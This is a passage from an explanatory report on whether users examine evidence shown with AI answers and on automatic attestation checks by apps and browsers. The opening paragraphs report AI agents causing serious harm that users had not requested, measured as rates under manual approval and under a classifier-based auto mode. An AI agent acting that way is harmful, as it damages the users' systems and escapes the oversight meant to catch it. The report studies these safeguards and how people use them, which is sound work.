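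Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, but the gap in the experiment is so wide that the classifier very probably does better than a typical user who clicks through prompts, though it may not do better than a careful one. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who really reviews every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to important systems.

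These figures come from coding, where most users have some technical knowledge. People who let an agent operate their browser or desktop may know less about the actions they approve, and their approval rates could differ.

Besides replacing the reviewer, users can reduce the number of actions that need review. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for Codex users, advises them to "fix the boundary first" if too many mundane actions need review, for example by adding folders that the agent may freely change. This applies the first goal in Felt's slides to agents.

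### Block, warn or stay silent

None of these studies tested a failed proof on an AI answer, so any recommendation is partly guesswork, but they do show which mistakes to avoid. The right response to a failed proof depends mainly on whether the service promised a proof and whether the user has already seen the answer.

If the service never promised a proof, the app should not warn users that one is missing. Almost no AI answers come with proofs today, so a person who receives 20 answers a day would see about 7,300 warnings a year. The students in the app-store experiment became much less careful after far fewer warnings.

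If the service promised a proof, the app should treat a missing proof like an invalid one, so that nobody can avoid the warning by leaving the proof out. When proofs arrive after the answers, as FlashProve's do, the app could wait until a deadline without showing a warning, try again if the proof has not arrived, and count the check as failed only if the retry also fails.

When a check fails before the user has sent anything, as can happen with private inference, the app should refuse to connect and offer no override. The user can't help with this decision, because a measurement that doesn't match its reference value may mean an attack or an update the provider forgot to publish, and the two look identical on a phone. Software can also handle this check more easily than it can judge an agent's commands, because it only has to compare fingerprints.

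When an answer is already on the screen, a warning makes sense, and Chrome's redesign is a good model. The warning should cover the answer, describe the problem in a sentence ("This answer may not have come from the model you chose") and have one prominent button. The button can say "Ask again", which would take most people only a few seconds. This is an advantage over browser warnings, which can usually only direct people away from the page they wanted. A smaller link could still reveal the original answer. But if the user is about to act on the answer through the app, by buying shares or running a command, the app should block that action until a check succeeds.

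All of this depends on keeping false alarms rare. Suppose 1 in 100 genuine answers fails its check for a harmless reason, such as a lost file or an outdated reference value. Someone who receives 20 answers a day would then see a false warning about every five days, and would soon learn to dismiss warnings. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, they would see one about every 16 months. A provider that is not yet close to the lower rate should send failed checks to its engineers and fix the causes before it starts warning users.

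## Whether people check the evidence AI products already show them

Most people seldom open the evidence that AI products already show them, but many trust an answer more because the evidence is there. Chatbots and search engines link to web pages that are supposed to support their answers, some images carry a signed record of their origin, and companies attach labels and disclaimers to AI systems. Researchers can therefore watch how people use evidence about AI instead of inferring it from how they treat browser padlocks.

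### How often people follow the links

Google shows AI Overviews, which are summaries with links to sources, above the results of many searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to be tracked. About 18% of their searches produced a summary, and they clicked a link in the summary on 1% of their visits to those pages.

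The true figure could be a little higher, because the researchers counted clicks on only the first three links in each summary. People also clicked on ordinary search results less often when there was a summary, in 8% of visits compared with 15% when there wasn't. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and found that this gap remained after they allowed for the wording of the searches and each person's habits. In more recent data, from January to April 2026, the company SparkToro found that click-through rates fell by nearly 60% when AI Overviews appeared, according to Search Engine Land.

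Readers of The Washington Post followed links much more often. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed a late-2024 experiment with 37,561 people who searched the newspaper's website. Some saw only the usual list of articles, and others also saw an AI answer above it that cited up to five articles. The AI answer raised the share of searches followed by a click on a cited article by 14 percentage points, while clicks on the ordinary results fell by 21 points.

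These readers had come to a newspaper's website, mainly to read articles, and the links led to more of that newspaper's articles, whereas many Google users only want a quick fact. Neither study recorded why people clicked, and Lee and colleagues point out that a reader may want more detail without doubting the answer. Even the Post's figure is therefore an upper limit on how often readers used the links to check an answer.

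### Asking people to get it right

People open more sources when asked to judge an answer, but still not many. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to question nine AI systems and judge the accuracy of their answers. ChatGPT's references got the most attention. Students hovered over about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references. Twelve students are too few for precise estimates, and they had a reason to check references that most users lack.

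Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, ran a larger test with 199 people. Each answered six obscure multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot first gave its own answer, which was wrong for about half of the questions. The chatbot was instructed to always link to its sources, and a web search button appeared below it. A browser extension recorded the pages participants visited.

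Eighty-two people consulted non-AI websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People's general trust in chatbots strongly predicted whether they checked other sites, but whether the chatbot's answer was wrong made no measurable difference.

Participants in this study checked much more than the people in Pew's data did. The questions were difficult, accuracy earned a small reward, and participants knew they were being studied. But they hardly used the evidence the chatbot offered. Its links accounted for only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited, and many described running a web search to see whether the results agreed with the chatbot.

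Searching the web is a sensible way to check a fact, since an independent source is usually better than one chosen by the system under suspicion. But a search can't verify a claim about how an AI system produced an answer, such as which model wrote it or whether a filter screened it. A user who wants to check such a claim has to rely on the evidence that comes with the answer, the kind that Yazan and colleagues' participants passed over.

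### What people say they do

Yazan and colleagues also asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot or check its answers. They classified 115 replies as describing conditional checking, which means looking something up only in certain cases, such as when the answer sounds wrong. But only 54 people visited non-AI websites for some questions and not for others. Some of the others may have checked selectively with another chatbot, so the mismatch may be smaller than it looks. Even so, people seem to think they check more selectively than they do.

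Other surveys have a similar problem. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports on a British survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. This doesn't necessarily contradict Pew's 1%, which comes from a different product and counts visits instead of people. Someone who opens one link a month could truthfully say they click on links. Likewise, if an AI company asked its customers whether they check proofs, people who had looked at one out of hundreds could say yes.

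### Trusting citations without reading them

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether citations increase trust even when they are irrelevant. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each, on any subject, and to rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some people got citations to relevant web pages, while others got random citations taken from the answers to earlier participants' questions.

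People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones. The relevant citations were weaker evidence than they appeared, because the researchers found them by running a web search on the finished answer. They were pages on the same subject that the chatbot had not used to write the answer.

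Participants checked the citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%), and 42% of participants checked at least once. A check meant only moving the mouse over the citation number, which displayed the page's address.

People gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues take this as support for the theory that trusting something means not monitoring it, so people who already doubt an answer are the ones who check. But checking may also have created doubt, because a web address about an unrelated subject would look odd. When people checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, no better than the 7.73 for answers with no citations. That comparison rests on few answers, and people chose when to check, so the study cannot separate the two explanations. The result does suggest that random citations lose their advantage among people who check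 them, but people did not check nine out of ten cited answers, so most of the advantage remained.

In a much larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as vaccines, inflation and gun control. References increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and broken, invalid or invented references did so as much as accurate ones.

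The two experiments probably had different results for bad citations because they used different kinds. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants could discover that a link led to the wrong subject just by moving the mouse over it. A broken link or an invented article can look plausible until someone tries to open it. Li and Aral's participants clicked more and spent longer on answers that had references, so some people made an effort, but not enough to reduce average trust in the false references.

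Outside the laboratory, *Search Arena* (2025) collected votes from people who asked their own questions and chose between two anonymous AI answers. These voters preferred answers with more citations. The researchers used a language model to judge, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. In their statistical model, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so both were associated with winning votes to about the same degree. Answers with many citations may be better in other ways, so this correlation does not prove that irrelevant citations persuaded anyone, but it fits well with the two experiments.

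Readers who skip the links miss useful information. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) examined how current AI models use web search results. On one set of questions, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers did not support the claim, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to up-to-date answers. A reader who opened all 727 would have found that only about one in 22 did not support its claim, but most of those would have exposed an outdated answer. At that rate, checking every citation is tedious but worthwhile when the answer matters.

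Like a citation, a per-response proof comes with one answer and supports a claim about it. But a proof is less likely to interest users, because most people can't understand the document behind a guardrail proof, whereas they can read a cited web page and may learn something from it. The 1% and 9.8% figures are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how often people would open proofs.

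Software, unlike people, can check a proof more easily than a citation. Working out whether a page supports a claim takes a person or another AI model, and either can get it wrong. A program can reject a forged proof in a few milliseconds without understanding the subject, but this helps only if a program runs the check. A chat window that displays "Guardrail attested" without any proof would mislead users in the same way as an invented reference, and Li and Aral's results suggest that it might persuade them just as well.

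### Content Credentials

Content Credentials, the evidence most like an attestation, are already attached to many photographs and AI-generated images. They are signed records of where a piece of media came from. Adobe's *Content Credentials overview* compares them to a nutrition label and says they include details about the creator and whether the image came from a camera, an AI system or an editing program such as Photoshop.

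The technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the camera or program writes a list of statements about the file's origin and edits, ties the list cryptographically to the file, and signs it with the same type of certificate websites use. Leica sold the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023, and image generators now attach these credentials to their output.

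A program that checks the signature can detect tampering with the record, but not whether the picture is misleading. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that the standard's designers did not intend it to establish authenticity, and criticizes some promotional material for suggesting otherwise. A genuine, correctly signed photograph of a flood can still appear above a caption that names the wrong city. Proof-of-guardrail has the same limit.

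Taking a screenshot of an image or uploading it to most websites removes its credentials, so people can't infer anything about an image from missing credentials.

To see the record, a person usually has to notice a small "Cr" icon and then act on it. C2PA's guidance for designers recommends showing the icon first, then letting people open a summary and, after that, the full record. Many people never see the icon. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) shows how several platforms displayed one AI-generated image in February 2026. LinkedIn added the icon automatically. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube showed a label after the poster opted in, which somebody who wanted to pass the image off as real would presumably not do.

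### What people conclude from a picture's history

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, showed 595 people in the United States and Britain an imitation Twitter feed. Participants rated how much they trusted each image or video and whether the claim that came with it was accurate. They then saw the same feed with panels they could open to see where each item came from, and gave new ratings.

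The records helped people recognize deceptive items, especially images assembled from two or more sources, where the history revealed the deception. For other items, some ratings rose and others fell, and people came to doubt some that were honest.

Some of the records were incomplete or invalid, as many would be in practice, and people trusted the items with these records less. Feng and colleagues conclude that people struggle to separate the credibility of the record from that of the content. An image's history might have a gap only because somebody edited the image in an old program. Similarly, people who noticed a failed proof might reject a good AI answer.

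Labels can also raise trust. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* describes an experiment in which 6,114 people, chosen to reflect the audiences of six major news sources in the United States, Britain and Norway, evaluated previews of news articles whose images either did or did not carry a provenance label. The labels increased trust in the platforms. This is compatible with Feng and colleagues' findings because their feed included deceptive images, which an accurate provenance history should make less believable, whereas the news experiment was about established publishers.

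*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that a simpler label, which states only that an image is AI-generated, helped people recognise false posts illustrated with AI images that carried it. But it also made people more likely to believe false posts with ordinary, unlabelled photographs. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a review of research on AI labels, reports that such labels also made people doubt true claims that came with AI images, so people were using a label about the picture to judge the claim beside it.

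People in that study did respond to a missing label, unlike the bank customers who typed their passwords even though the padlock was missing. They had judged a series of posts, some labeled and some not, so they could see the difference. They also took a missing label as a good sign, whereas a missing guardrail badge is supposed to make people more careful.

Participants in all these experiments had to rate what they saw, so the results are better evidence of how people interpret a record than of how many would notice an icon while scrolling. Feng and colleagues' participants asked for quicker ways to judge credibility at a glance, which suggests that even people with a reason to read the details would prefer a verdict.

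### Certification labels

A certification label offers such a verdict, stating that someone has examined an AI system and found it acceptable. An attested audit does much the same, but a label usually involves no cryptography. In an early study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 people and found that labels increased their trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, particularly when the stakes were high. Both are self-reported attitudes, and a person can hold either without finding out who awarded the label or what it covers.

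Later interviews suggest that people care who issues a label. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), many interviewees liked the idea of labels from a central authority, and one thought companies shouldn't be able to make up their own. Interviewees disagreed on whether companies could certify themselves. There was also concern that technical measurements on a label would overwhelm end users or fail to interest them.

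People who want an independent certifier may not check that there was one. A signature could help, because an app could use it to confirm that the label came from the body it names. Someone would still have to decide whether that body's approval was trustworthy.

### Disclaimers

Disclaimers such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" contain no evidence for users to open or verify. They are still relevant because an honest badge would need a similar line explaining what the proof leaves out.

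Research on whether disclaimers work is inconsistent. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) cites studies in which disclaimers made people more cautious and less likely to rely too heavily on AI, and others in which experienced users ignored them. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small exploratory study, asked 52 people to rate short passages about finance, medicine and AI, some with a disclaimer in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. People rated their trust at 3.94 out of 5 on average. A few took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, which made them more confident in the text.

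Participants in Todkar's study rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, from 1 to 5. Those who saw it in bold gave an average of 3.40, and those who saw no disclaimer gave 3.12. The difference between the placements was not statistically significant. If people report a moderate influence from a disclaimer they weren't shown, a company can't learn whether its disclaimers work by asking customers.

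### When disclosure does lead to checking

More detailed information can lead people to look further, but it can also hurt whoever provides it. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment with news articles that disclosed how the publisher had used AI, who had overseen the work and who was accountable for it. The detailed disclosures led people to check sources more often, but also reduced trust and subscriptions, even though the same people had said they preferred detail.

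Li and Aral found a similar penalty when they coloured passages of an AI answer according to the model's confidence. The colours lowered trust even when some of them signalled high confidence, while references raised it whether or not they were real. Lower trust can be the right response to an uncertain answer, so neither result means the disclosure failed. But both give companies a commercial reason to prefer a short badge and a link, even if hardly anyone follows the link.

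## When the app, browser or phone does the checking

Few people open the evidence that comes with an AI answer, but a phone or browser can check it every time without the user's attention. Browsers already check websites this way, and Apple and Meta have built similar checks into their private AI services. These checks show only that a server is running software on an approved list, so the user still depends on whoever wrote the checking software and whoever decides what goes on the list.

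### How browsers took over the job

A browser checks every site's certificate by the same rules before it sends anything private. If the certificate passes, the page loads and the user doesn't see the check. If it fails, the browser stops and usually lets the user decide whether to continue. *Transparent Attested DNS for Confidential Computing Services* (Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can rely on a site's name without seeing its certificates, network addresses or server settings.

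The same sequence suits private inference, because the client can check the attestation before it sends the prompt. Biderman, Narayan and Ré built a research prototype that does this and described it in *Mind the Trust Gap*. The check added two to six seconds at the start of each chat, which people would notice but could probably tolerate. After that, the TEE slowed a large model's answers to long prompts by less than 1%.

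### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's AI features run on the user's device when they can and send harder requests to Private Cloud Compute. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes what happens before a request leaves the device.

1. The device asks for a group of available servers. The system that picks them doesn't know who is asking, so it can't steer a particular person to a particular server.
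2. The device checks each server's certificate, which shows that the hardware passed Apple's inspections.
3. It compares each server's measurement with the software releases in a public transparency log.
4. It encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can decrypt it.

None of these steps involves the user. A browser can offer to continue to a site with a bad certificate, but under Apple's design, a server that fails the check has no key to read the request. There is no warning, so this avoids the problem of users clicking through warnings, which Google spent years trying to solve in Chrome.

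Since Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, the hardware has included Intel and Nvidia chips. Apple keeps a tamper-evident record of every Google machine in the system. For components that could leak data if compromised, it bases the software's attestation on at least two independent vendors. Apple said the Google servers would get all the protections gradually during a summer preview period. Because the device checks for software that Apple has approved, it would presumably have accepted these servers before all the protections were in place.

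### WhatsApp's Incognito Chat

*The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) explains that WhatsApp users' messages to Meta's AI assistant reached Meta in readable form until the company introduced Incognito Chat. Users open an incognito session with an icon in the assistant's chat and end it by leaving the app or locking the phone (Quartz, 2026). Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) promises a conversation "that only you can see".

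The phone does much more than the screen suggests. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company updated in October 2026, sets out the procedure. The phone first connects through another company's relay, which hides the user's network address from Meta. It then sends a random number to a TEE. Software in the TEE creates a new encryption key and asks the AMD processor to sign a report covering the key, the random number and the measurements of the software. The phone accepts the server only if the report passes several tests:

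- The signature must lead back to AMD's root key, which WhatsApp carries inside the app.
- The report must contain the phone's own random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
- It must cover the key for this connection, which shows that the phone is talking to the TEE described in the report.
- The processor's firmware must be recent enough.
- Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, must have signed the fingerprints of the components that WhatsApp's rules list, and none of them may have expired or been withdrawn.

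Cloudflare's signatures let WhatsApp store Cloudflare's public key in the app instead of a list of approved fingerprints. WhatsApp accepts any component that Cloudflare has recorded in the right category. A stored list would need updating every week, because Meta releases a new version of the basic server software that often. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe this problem with the messaging app Signal, whose contact-finding service also uses TEEs. A signature on the basic software lasts for weeks and one on an AI model for months. Meta publishes a list of withdrawn components every three hours.

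Cloudflare's signature means that a component is on record, with a date and a serial number, not that Cloudflare has judged whether it protects privacy. Meta's stated goal is that any attempt to weaken the protection should either stop data from being sent or become "publicly discoverable". The phone can stop the data, but someone has to find a discoverable change before that helps users.

### What the user can still usefully read

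WhatsApp also lets users export a report of what they have sent to the system, though this feature is off by default. The report contains the attestation, AMD's certificates and Cloudflare's signatures, which most people won't understand, but it also lists the messages the app sent and the answers it received. A user could look through it for messages they never meant to share. The automatic check can't find these, because an app could send too much to a genuine TEE.

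Reading also helps with web searches. When a question needs recent information, the AI model writes a search query, which leaves the TEE in plain text and passes through Meta's ordinary servers to a search engine. Meta says that it does not link queries to users' identities, and it limits them to 100 characters each and five per prompt. But 100 characters are enough for a person's name and diagnosis, and the attestation would be valid even if the query included them. WhatsApp shows the exact query with the answer, so someone who had asked about a friend's illness could see what the search engine received, but only after the query had been sent. The only way to keep queries from being sent is to turn web search off in advance.

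### What outsiders can inspect

Apple promises to publish the program files of every production release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out first. Apple also provides tools, described in its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, that let anyone with a suitable Mac check that the log is consistent, start up a release, send requests to a demonstration model and modify the software to study it. Apple has also published the source code of some components, including the program on the user's device that enforces the check.

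The 90-day limit means that an iPhone can accept software that outsiders haven't yet had a chance to examine. Apple can't later deny having used it, because nobody can remove an entry from the log without detection. That helps researchers expose a bad release, but it doesn't help people whose data the release has already processed.

Meta gives "eligible researchers" its program files, the lists of withdrawn components and the identities of authorised servers. It keeps the AI models and their system prompts (standing instructions from the company) private, and only their fingerprints go into the log. A researcher could see that the instructions had changed but could not read them. This secrecy matters less for a promise of privacy than it would for a promise of good advice, because Meta says none of the private material is executable code.

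The white paper adds in a footnote that Cloudflare's record is "a simple log" and does not use a Merkle tree, a structure in which one short hash covers every entry. Outsiders therefore have to trust Cloudflare to preserve old entries, whereas a Merkle tree would let them detect changes mathematically.

There have also been doubts about whether the log was working. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 of the log's categories in May. Thirty still had their initial serial number, and the other ten had never started. The number is supposed to rise with every signature, so it should have risen in any active category. The finding does not show that Meta could read anyone's conversations. Phones may have been receiving valid signatures while the public record was not being updated. In that case, the automatic check would have worked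 normally, but outsiders would have had little to inspect.

### Faults that a valid attestation would have hidden

The security company Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's system before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. The company's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes four that could have let a compromised server pass the phone's check.

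Two of them involved data that the measurement did not cover, so the fingerprint would have matched even during an attack. The server loaded some settings after the hardware had taken the measurement, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used a setting to start an extra program, such as one that copied every message. The server also accepted unmeasured descriptions of its own hardware. An attacker could have described a fake device with access to the TEE's memory and used it to read messages or encryption keys.

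The other two were mistakes in the checking procedure. WhatsApp took the firmware's version number from the firmware itself instead of from AMD's signed certificate, so old firmware with known security holes could have passed as new. The report also lacked the random number from the phone, so someone who had broken into one TEE once could have copied its report and keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and received users' messages indefinitely.

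Meta fixed all four before the launch. Of the 28 problems, it resolved 16 fully and four partly, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. A careful user could not have found any of the four described above by clicking on a badge, because the badge would have opened a valid report. Automatic checks avoid millions of lapses of attention by users, but the few mistakes in the checks affect everyone at once. This is usually an improvement, because one expert can find such a mistake and one update can correct it for every user. Until that happens, careful users are no safer than anyone else.

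### Badges under every answer

Some smaller services show their checks to the user. Tresor, a private AI chat service, puts a badge in the box where people type. The badge is green with the words "Your chat is fully private!", amber if something needs attention, or grey if the service has not yet confirmed the attestation. After each answer, a shield turns green for "Verified" or red for "Verification failed". Clicking the shield opens the hardware's attestation and the fingerprints of the message and the answer.

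Tresor's help page tells users that they don't need to check every message because the software does so automatically. It recommends the details mainly to compliance officers and IT teams. The shield therefore shows that the software has already made the check. At least one similar service suggests that users compare the software's fingerprint with the latest official release themselves, but the evidence on citations and certificate warnings gives little reason to expect that many will.

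Timing matters more than the number of badges. The shield appears after the message has been sent, so a red one could reveal a loss of privacy but not prevent it. The badge in the typing box appears early enough, but users would have to notice it and wait. Tresor's help page says that grey is normal just after the page loads, so regular users would often see harmless grey badges and would probably get used to typing without waiting. If an app held the message back until the check succeeded, users would not need to notice the colour.

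### From safety numbers to key transparency

Secure messaging apps faced a similar problem for years. To encrypt a message, the app has to fetch the recipient's public key from the company's server. An attacker who compromised the server could substitute their own key and read the message, even though the encryption itself worked perfectly.

Signal's original defence was the safety number, a long string that two people could compare in person or over another trusted channel. If their numbers matched, nobody had swapped the keys. The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are* states that almost nobody compared them. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible, since comparing them took effort from both people and nearly always found nothing wrong.

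In August 2026, Signal added an automatic alternative to comparing safety numbers. Yen (2026), in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, says that checks by the user's app, the user's contacts and outside auditors together give the same assurance. The method is a form of key transparency, which makes everyone's app work from the same directory of public keys. Trail of Bits (2026) runs one of the three auditors and wrote its auditing software from scratch, which makes it less likely to share a fault with Signal's software.

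WhatsApp has a similar directory, which Cloudflare audits. The directory is a tree of hashes. Each user's entry has a hash, and neighbouring hashes combine, level by level, into a single hash at the top called the root. A change to any key changes the root. Cloudflare can follow these changes without seeing anyone's contact details.

An attacker who controls the server and wants to read what Alice sends to Bob has to give Alice's phone a false key for Bob. If the false key goes into the shared directory, Bob's phone can find a key there that it did not create. If the attacker shows Alice a separate copy of the directory, its root will not match the one the auditors have seen. Either way, software can detect the fraud without Alice and Bob having to meet.

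Automatic checking hasn't fully replaced the manual method. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* says that the automatic check may become unavailable, for example when a contact changes their phone number, and recommends comparing safety numbers in that case. Users who have never compared them before are unlikely to start then.

Key transparency is an encouraging precedent for private AI, but a user's phone can recognise a false key in that user's name only because it holds the real one. It has no such reference for the software an AI company's server should be running. A log can ensure that everyone sees the same list of releases, and a phone can check that the server is running one of them, but somebody still has to examine the releases to find out what they do.

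### When the provider writes the checking software

Meta, like Apple, writes the software that checks its own servers, whereas a browser and the bank website it checks normally come from different organisations. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues warn that a company in this position could give selected users a rogue app that accepts rogue servers. The values WhatsApp relies on, including AMD's root key, Cloudflare's key and the oldest acceptable firmware, are all inside the app, so Meta could change any of them with an update.

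An installed app leaves a copy that researchers can study. A chat service on a web page is harder to examine, because the page's code comes from the provider and can differ from one visit or visitor to the next. In *RA-WEBs*, Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2024) found that no browser could check the attestation without added software. They cite a survey in which 53.1% of people said they would stop using a service, or consider stopping, if it required them to install something. They also doubt that browser makers will solve this soon, since nobody can force browser makers to adopt a standard.

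Choosing the reference values is also a problem, even for people who don't run a commercial service. In the prototype by Biderman and colleagues, the client compared the server's measurement with a value the researchers had published themselves. The demonstration ran on Microsoft's cloud, where part of the software was closed, so users also had to trust Microsoft. Both checks could succeed without anyone outside knowing what all the code did.

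### A verifier in a pop-up window

RA-WEBs, a system proposed by Akama and colleagues, works in existing browsers. The service gives its source code and attestation to an independent verifier, which checks that they match. The verifier then watches the public logs of web certificates and alerts users if a new certificate for the site contains a key it doesn't recognise, since the site may have moved to a different machine. A log can take up to a day to list a certificate, so an impostor might go unnoticed for that long.

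The user sees the result on the verifier's website, in a pop-up window. Browsers won't open this window automatically, so the user has to click a button on the service's page. Akama and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious service would leave the button out. Users who never click are protected only by the verifier's alerts, and the design relies on the verifier and the service not conspiring.

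### Attaching attestations to website names

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues avoid the extra click by building attestation into the domain name system (DNS), the directory that browsers already use to turn a site's name into a network address. In their system, attested DNS, a site such as a private chatbot at www.service.conf can be listed in the directory only if its server passes a check.

1. The chatbot's owner publishes a registration policy, which states what code and what kinds of TEE may run under that name.
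2. When a server starts, its TEE produces an attestation that covers the code, the server's address, its public key and the name www.service.conf.
3. The attested DNS service compares the attestation with the policy. If it passes, the service adds the address, the key and the attestation to the directory.
4. When a user visits the site, a browser extension requests the attestation along with the address. It verifies the attestation before it opens the connection.
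5. A transparency log keeps every policy, attestation and directory record.

The operator of the directory could cheat too, so the directory runs in TEEs, and the extension checks their attestation. Each part of the directory certifies the parts below it, much as .org points to the sites whose names end in .org, so the extension needs only a few starting points instead of the correct fingerprint for every chatbot. The extension makes its requests alongside those the browser already makes, so the added delay was negligible in tests.

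This addresses several weaknesses in Apple's and Meta's arrangements. The chatbot company doesn't have to supply the checking software, and one extension works for every participating service. When the company updates its server, it either registers the new version under the existing policy or publishes a revised policy, so users don't need a new app. If the company gave one user a different policy from everyone else, the log would make the difference easier to detect.

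People without the extension also get some protection. The system controls which servers can obtain ordinary web certificates for the chatbot's name, so an unmodified browser would normally reach a server that had passed the check. These users would be relying on the directory to have checked the server properly, and on other people's extensions to detect the problem if it hadn't.

The chatbot's owner still decides what goes in the policy. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues assume that the owner writes it in line with what users expect, and they say that the system alone does not guarantee that submitted data stays confidential. A company could register a program that saves every conversation and sends it to an advertiser. The program would match its policy, the extension would approve the connection, and the page would load without a warning. An outsider who obtained and read the code could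 find the evidence in the log.

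## Outside reviewers, resellers and hired auditors

Security researchers, companies that resell AI models and hired auditors do some of the checking that a phone can't, such as reading an AI company's published code and objecting if something is wrong. They find problems that ordinary users could not, though often months late. After a series of security incidents in November 2026, a reseller stopped sending customers to one provider, which affected that provider's business more than any other response did.

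### How Certificate Transparency divides the work

In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of website certificates. The signatures were genuine, so a browser that trusted DigiNotar would normally have accepted the certificates. Website owners had no complete public list to check for certificates they had not ordered. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the attack motivated the creation of such a list, called Certificate Transparency.

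Four groups share the work:

- Certificate authorities check that an applicant controls a website's name and then sign the certificate.
- Log operators, which are several independent organisations including Cloudflare, keep public records of the certificates.
- Many modern browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with signed proof that at least two logs have recorded it.
- Monitors search the logs for certificates that a website's owner did not request. The owner can do this or pay a service to do it.

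A browser can check for the logs' signatures on every connection, but it can't tell which certificates a bank has ordered. The bank can search the logs for any it didn't order, without knowing anything about its visitors' browsers. Visitors benefit from both checks without having to do anything themselves.

The logs let somebody find a bad certificate only after an authority has issued it, and an attacker can use it in the meantime. How well the system protects people therefore depends on how quickly the monitors notice.

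### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Millions of devices use Cloudflare's service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 to look up the addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. An attacker with one of these certificates, its private key and the ability to intercept traffic could have impersonated the service to any device that trusted Fina. Windows trusted Fina by default, but Android, Chrome, and Apple's and Mozilla's software did not.

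Fina told Cloudflare that it had made the certificates for internal testing and had entered the wrong address. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

Fina had submitted the certificates to the public logs. The first became valid on 18 February 2024, and the first public comment about the problem appeared 561 days later, on 1 September 2025, on the discussion site Hacker News. Fina revoked five of the twelve within 33 minutes of issuing them, but one remained valid for 102 days.

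Cloudflare was better placed to notice than almost any other organisation, because it operates certificate logs and runs a monitoring service that alerts customers to this problem. It admits to three failures in monitoring its own certificates. Its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. It had not filtered its alerts well enough, and it owned too many names for staff to review everything by hand. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all of its domains. Cloudflare's engineers had much the same trouble as people who dismiss certificate warnings in a browser, since nearly all the certificates they could have checked were harmless.

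Reporting the problem was also difficult. Cloudflare staff misjudged two reports that arrived through the company's official channel for security flaws on 2 and 3 September. Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, then described the certificates on a public mailing list and noted that three were still valid. Cloudflare replied about half an hour later. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

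The discovery was also partly luck, as Cloudflare acknowledges. Browsers require logged certificates, but most programs that look up internet addresses do not, so Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs and they would still have worked in those programs.

This precedent is partly encouraging for AI attestations, because strangers with no formal role found the certificates and got them withdrawn. The delay is less encouraging, particularly since anyone who knows that 1.1.1.1 belongs to Cloudflare can see from the log entry that something is odd. With a log of AI software, a reviewer has to read the code behind an entry to spot a problem. Cloudflare also signs and records the components WhatsApp's private AI service may use. Its lapse over 1.1.1.1 is a reason to want other people reading that record too, though it doesn't show that anything is wrong with it.

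### What reviewers saw at NEAR AI

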